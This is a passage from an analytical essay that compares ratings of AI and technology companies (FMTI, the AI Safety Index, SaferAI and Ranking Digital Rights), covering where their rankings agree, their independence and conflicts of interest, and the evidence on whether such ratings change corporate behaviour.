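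Some of these scores are already old. The FMTI scores are for models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which companies have since replaced. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that version with a substantially different one on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its current scores may differ from those in the table, which come from Stelling and colleagues. The July edition of the AI Safety Index appears to be the latest, though the institute publishes two a year and released the previous winter's edition in December.

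### Where the rankings agree and disagree

Of the five companies that all three AI ratings cover, Anthropic always comes first and xAI always comes last. The order in between changes:

| Place | FMTI | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 2 | Google | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 3 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| 4 | Meta | Meta | Google DeepMind |
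| 5 | xAI | xAI | xAI |

Anthropic's lead in FMTI is more impressive than it looks, because its three competitors here had written their own reports, whereas Anthropic had only responded to its initial scores. But the lead depends on which companies are compared. In the full FMTI ranking, Anthropic came fourth, far behind IBM, which scored 95.

FMTI's breakdown by topic helps explain why Google ranks above OpenAI there but below it in the other two ratings. Google disclosed more about how it acquired training data, earning 4 of 12 points against OpenAI's 1. It also did better on model access and release. But OpenAI did better on safety topics, which the other two ratings concentrate on. It earned 3 of 5 points for risks and 4 of 5 for safeguards, while Google earned 1 and 2.

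SaferAI rated Meta above Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20% overall, partly because of Meta's commitments on risk modelling. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, the highest of the 12 companies. It had published scenarios for the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. Google DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%, but lower on the other three dimensions. Four more percentage points in any one dimension would have tied Google DeepMind with Meta overall.

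The AI Safety Index puts the two companies in the opposite order by a much clearer margin, with 2.01 for Google DeepMind and 1.32 for Meta. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, a separate rating by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both ratings consider more than the frameworks, so Meta may have written the slightly better framework while doing less safety work outside it.

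### How independent are the ratings?

Agreement among three ratings on the best and worst company is less convincing if they share evidence and criteria. The AI Safety Index draws on SaferAI's work in its Safety Frameworks domain, which makes the two more likely to agree. The effect seems small, because the five companies stay in the same order if we leave out that domain and average the other five letter grades. The index is also linked to FMTI, though less closely, because two of the benchmarks in its Current Harms domain come from the Stanford centre that helped create FMTI.

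The larger problem is that all three ratings depend on what the same companies publish. A company with a big policy team can write a detailed framework, publish long model cards and answer questionnaires, so it will probably score well on all three. That work may reflect real care about safety, but agreement between the ratings doesn't show that it does.

The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its own survey through one of ten indicators in one of six domains. With equal weights, that credit would add at most 0.07 points to a company's overall score, which is still more than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Outsiders can't tell whether the survey made the difference, because the reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

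The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may have helped, but companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer. Companies earn credit for cooperating, and their answers also give reviewers evidence that is often unavailable elsewhere. For example, 16 of the questions concern whistleblowing, the subject of three indicators. It would be cleaner to use the answers as evidence without also rewarding companies for sending them.

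SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of the AI company G42. G42 came third in SaferAI's ratings with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in a footnote. A company that takes SaferAI's advice should do well on SaferAI's criteria, which may be good if the criteria are sound, but an outside group should still have scored G42's framework.

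FMTI has ties to companies too. Kevin Klyman, one of its leading researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the team had finalized the scores by then and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's work. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which the index does not score. The team also asked outsiders to review its new indicators. One of them was Nathan Lambert, who had helped write the sharp criticism of the first edition.

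The AI Safety Index relies on seven volunteer reviewers. The institute selected them partly for having no conflicts of interest, but they aren't neutral about the subject. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. In comments on the July edition, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel with more sceptics of existential risk might have weighed the evidence differently. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so one person's opinion can count for more than a seventh of a grade.

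Mistral, which came last and so had an obvious reason to complain, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. A poor fit might excuse a low grade for existential safety, but it does less to explain Mistral's F for Current Harms, where the institute relies heavily on how models perform in tests.

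### Disclosure and practice

None of the four ratings can verify most of what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and its survey has the same limitation because the companies supply the answers. The World Benchmarking Alliance reported large improvements in the governance scores of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, but added that it was unclear how these translated into practice.

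Taking frameworks at face value can be too harsh on companies as well as too generous. A company with careful internal procedures but a short framework would get a low score from SaferAI. Companies can also change a commitment before anyone holds them to it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework in August omitted those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence but scored only the final text, so xAI could lose credit for its vaguer thresholds but not for releasing a model that exceeded the earlier ones.

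The security of model weights is one area where outsiders can find out little. If thieves copied the weights of a powerful model, they could run it without the company's safeguards. Eight of the 13 companies in FMTI earned the point for disclosing how they try to prevent this. SaferAI gives credit for security measures that a company sets out in its framework. The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies' investment in protecting their weights, because companies rarely disclose it. None of the ratings tests whether a company's defences would prevent theft.

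## How are the ratings meant to change companies, and do they?

None of the raters can order a company to do anything, so each relies on a theory of change, an account of how publishing a rating should alter what companies do. All four theories start with a company that sees its score and wants a better one. They differ in who else is supposed to put pressure on the company.

### The four theories of change

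Maréchal's *Ranking Digital Rights* (2015) explained the project's elaborate early theory of how its index would change companies. The index would shame poor performers into improving before the next edition and bring the best good publicity. The indicators give concrete steps, so companies would not have to work out for themselves how to improve. Users could choose services by their scores, investors could tell sincere companies from those that only talked about responsibility, and campaigners could confront companies with unflattering comparisons. The index would also show lawmakers which laws stopped companies from respecting rights, and they might change those laws for fear that their national champions would lose out to foreign rivals.

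Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Theory of Change* adds a role for researchers, who can apply the method to local companies and test whether companies follow their stated policies. Companies have more reason to follow those policies if they expect someone to check.

In its April 2026 statement, Ranking Digital Rights wrote that on some fronts the biggest technology companies would not close the most critical gaps any time soon. It plans to run all its new projects as partnerships with paid collaborators, giving priority to small, under-resourced groups. It also wants to support smaller platforms and Indigenous data projects that offer people an alternative. The original theory depended on the big companies responding, but the new one could work even if they don't, as long as people have alternatives they can use.

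The Stanford team behind FMTI relies on employees to push for disclosure inside their companies. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues suspected that companies disclosed nothing on some subjects because nobody there had considered whether to. A company's responsible AI team could use the list of indicators, and the published reasons for each, to argue for disclosure. Since the second edition, the Stanford researchers have also asked developers for reports and discussed the scores with them, so some of the persuasion happens before publication.

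FMTI is also meant for lawmakers, who can borrow its definitions and use its scores to see where companies disclose least. For instance, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act was too vague about what developers should disclose about copyrighted training data, and offered their own definition.

The AI Safety Index is meant to work more simply. Experts give companies public grades that anyone can understand, along with recommendations, and companies are expected to improve to avoid bad grades. SaferAI compares safety frameworks criterion by criterion, so a company can see what its competitors already promise and can hardly call the same promise impossible. Its ratings can also help regulators judge these frameworks, which laws such as California's SB 53 are coming to rely on. Wan and colleagues note that policymakers in the United States, the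 European Union and elsewhere have required companies to draft and disclose risk thresholds, a central part of these frameworks.

### What happened after RDR published its scores

RDR has the longest record, and its early years look like a success. According to RDR's *Our Impact*, more than half of the companies in the first index had improved their disclosures and policies by the second. The next two editions each covered 22 companies, and 17 and then 19 of them made positive changes.

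These counts don't show what caused the changes. Some individual cases are better evidence, because a change that closely matches the criticism is less likely to be a coincidence. Facebook lost points in the first index because its report on government requests did not make clear which services it covered. Facebook then updated the report to name them, according to New America's *Ranking—and Improving—Digital Rights*. MTN, a telecommunications company, cited RDR as a key source of standards for its first transparency report. Telefónica carried out all three recommendations from its 2019 report card.

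In 2018, Lauren Kogen, a researcher at Temple University, looked for direct evidence that the ratings change companies. RDR hired Kogen for an evaluation that the US State Department, one of RDR's funders, required. Kogen read RDR's internal documents and interviewed 12 company representatives, 11 of them from the 22 ranked companies. Eight said their companies had changed their disclosures in line with RDR's recommendations. Fifteen of the ranked companies had also discussed their preliminary results with RDR, which suggests that they cared about their scores.

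This is good evidence that the index had some effect. But half of the ranked companies gave no interview, and the ones that cared least about the index were probably the least likely to talk. Also, the companies changed what they wrote, which doesn't show that anyone's privacy was better protected. Kogen concluded that the index was influencing companies, but that the extent was unclear.

Kogen's *From Statistics to Stories* (2024) uses the same evaluation to examine another step in RDR's theory, how campaigners use the scores. It draws on interviews with representatives of 14 civil society organizations, nine of them in the United States. The interviewees valued the index because it gave them credible numbers to support their anecdotes when they lobbied companies and policymakers. But seven organizations that knew the index and thought it highly relevant had used it only superficially.

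The main obstacle to campaigners using the index was its size. Each edition produced more than 10,000 data points, and although this detail made the index credible, it also put campaigners off. Many of them wanted RDR to pick out the stories for them. In Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements*, Kogen replied that RDR could never write every story that every group needed, least of all at the right moment. Kogen suggested teaching campaigners to find stories themselves, which might only mean looking up one indicator and seeing which company did best.

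Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) counts 13 global campaigns that drew on its data. RDR reported in *Advocacy groups urge companies to respond to 2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018) that the advocacy group Access Now and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had urged all 22 companies to respond publicly to the 2018 findings. Access Now later made one key recommendation to each of 14 technology companies. Nine had not replied when the Centre published *Access Now calls on 14 big tech companies*.

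The 2025 results are less encouraging. Most companies improved, but for the third edition in a row none scored above 50%, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. Microsoft took first place without improving on its 2022 score. X, formerly Twitter, fell from first place to seventh, the largest drop in the index's history. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* quotes RDR's finding that the drop coincided with X going private and eliminating its human rights team. X also reportedly removed transparency reports going back to 2011.

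Years at the top of the ranking did not keep X from retreating, and its fall suggests how much RDR's theory depends on who owns and staffs a company. As a private company, X had no public shareholders for campaigners to mobilize, and without a human rights team, it had fewer people inside to argue for RDR's recommendations.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made the most progress, which the Alliance attributed to a regulatory crackdown by President Xi Jinping and pressure from international investors. RDR aims to change companies partly through investors, so it might deserve some of the credit if these investors used its scores, but the Alliance did not say that they had. All three companies still disclosed nothing about government demands to restrict content or hand over user data, and a Chinese regulator is unlikely to press them to do so.

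### Why FMTI scores rose and fell

The average FMTI score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The rise is easier to explain than the fall.

In 2024 the Stanford team stopped searching for public information and instead asked developers to submit reports. Fourteen of the 19 it contacted agreed. According to Bommasani and colleagues, each disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is stronger evidence that the index influenced companies than a rising average score, because they released the information in reports written for the index.

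Some of these disclosures took little effort. Several companies, for example, clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. Others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. All eight returning developers improved their scores, by 19 points on average, but AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only one. Part of the gain probably came from the new method, since developers could point to public information that the researchers' search had missed.

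The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The team had replaced or revised nearly all the indicators, making some stricter. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four finished below the average. Half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024.

The new companies explain part of the decline. The average for the six companies in all three editions fell by 11 points, from about 54 in 2024 to 43 in 2025, while the overall average fell by 17. The change in reporting probably explains some of the decline too, because the seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, not far below the overall 2024 average.

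But some companies did start disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of them in 2025. Stricter indicators can't explain that change, because the company stopped giving the figures. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, though Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. They scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they have reasons to ask about its data and testing. If this is right, the index works best when customers already want the information.

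Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft of a model's weights, and said that FMTI had led some of the eight to do so. Earlier, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on weight security.

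It may have, but comparing the two studies doesn't show much. Only six companies were in both. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already earned some credit in the earlier study. Meta had earned none and, judging by FMTI's breakdown of scores by topic, still earned no points. Only IBM clearly went from no credit to some.

### Influence on laws

Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of FMTI was incorporated into major policy efforts, including the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. This is plausible, since 100 ready-made definitions are useful to someone drafting a law. But the European Parliament's position on the AI Act, adopted four months before the first FMTI came out, already included some transparency requirements. To measure the index's contribution, someone would have to compare successive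 drafts and ask the people who wrote them.

RDR's influence is easier to trace in a smaller case. Researchers at The New School adapted its method to evaluate internet providers in New York City. Their results helped inform a 2018 City Council bill that would have stopped cable companies from refusing service to customers who did not consent to the collection of their personal information. An official in the mayor's technology office credited RDR. The bill shows that a rating can influence lawmakers, but introducing a bill does not by itself change what cable companies do.

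### The safety ratings so far

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings are younger, and there is less evidence that they have changed anything. The companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey evidently took the index seriously enough to spend staff time on it. But answering a survey is a weak sign of influence, and companies' cooperation can fade, as it did with FMTI in 2025.

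Companies have weakened some of the commitments that these ratings reward. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and xAI's final framework omitted the capability thresholds in its draft.

A lower score was evidently not enough to prevent either change. This is unsurprising for a pause, which could hurt a company far more than a bad rating would if its competitors kept going. A weaker pledge may also be more honest, if the company has stopped promising something it never expected to do, but SaferAI's method can't distinguish this from a company deciding to do less.

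### Gaming and cosmetic transparency

Ratings do little good if companies can raise their scores without improving. Bommasani and colleagues raised this problem about their own index in 2023. They thought developers might try to earn points by explaining why they would not disclose something, or by adding minor details on the easiest indicators. The first edition made this possible because the scorers usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point. The researchers advised people to use the index alongside other measures of a company's conduct, and the 2025 revision made several indicators stricter.

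Stricter indicators don't help when a company discloses more but behaves no better. The Stanford team replied that disclosure is a first step, because it lets other people judge the company's practices. This is reasonable, but it depends on those people having the time and skill, and Kogen's interviews suggest that many campaigners don't, at least with a dataset as large as RDR's.

Major technology companies have also used transparency to look responsible and avoid further scrutiny, according to the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, whom Bommasani and colleagues cite. A company might likewise support disclosure rules, hoping to avoid rules that would force it to pay data workers more or give up a risky product. The Stanford team told policymakers that transparency is no substitute for substantive change. But it also said that disclosure rules may be the better choice on many subjects for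 now, because stricter rules could hurt small and open developers the most. These positions are compatible, but a lobbyist could easily quote only the second.

Kogen raised a related concern about RDR. The index checks whether a platform tells users why it removed their posts but does not judge which posts it should remove, so it could lend legitimacy to a platform that explains its rules clearly and still does harm. RDR now says that when it talks to companies, its role is not to "facilitate transparency washing". Its plan for quick, collaborative investigations of companies is more promising than this assurance, especially if the investigations examine what companies do as well as what they publish.

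SaferAI's comparisons carry a similar risk, because a company can use them to find passages to imitate. Copying a competitor's promise is useful if the company then keeps it, and a law that held companies to their frameworks would make empty promises riskier. The AI Safety Index is harder to game with documents alone, since its reviewers also see test results and news reports.

### Separating a rating's effect from other causes

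In 2015, Maréchal listed the effectiveness of rankings as a subject for future research and warned that it would be hard to quantify and causes would be hard to establish. Both are still difficult, but some methods would help.

One way to test whether ratings change companies is to compare companies that a rater has scored with similar companies that it hasn't. Bommasani and colleagues took inspiration from a face recognition example. In 2017, researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested those three companies' systems again, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos. The original three had considerably reduced their disparities, while Amazon's and Kairos's were about as large as the first three's had been in 2017. If general progress in the industry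 had caused the improvement, Amazon's and Kairos's systems should have improved too.

Five systems are a small sample, but the same design could work for AI company ratings. The 2024 FMTI was not a clean test because newly rated developers also wrote reports for the index, so they were already responding to it. A better test would score some companies from public information, without contacting them, before and after their competitors were rated.

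A company that improves only where a law applies, and soon after the law takes effect, is probably responding to the law rather than the ratings. Ranking Digital Rights' *3. Governance* contrasts the French company Orange's strong governance score with its weaker results elsewhere in the index, and points to a 2017 French law that imposes a "duty of vigilance" on multinational corporations. Orange's membership in the Global Network Initiative, a group that promotes free expression and privacy in the industry, is another possible explanation. Microsoft, Telefónica, Verizon Media and Vodafone were also members, and they too scored over 80% on governance.

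A rater could test whether investors or competition, rather than its rating, led a company to disclose more by tracking a few disclosures that it doesn't score. If investors or customers were demanding more openness in general, the unscored disclosures should improve too. If only the scored ones improved, the rating would be the more likely cause, though the company might also be gaming it.

Raters could also ask companies whether they would have made the changes behind each improved score without the rating. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a public commitment, what they did to meet it and whether they would have done the same without it. Companies might flatter the rater or hide a commercial motive, so raters would need to check their answers against internal documents or the dates of decisions. Kogen had access to RDR's internal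 documents but not to the companies', which would show whether a team proposed a change before or after it saw the score.
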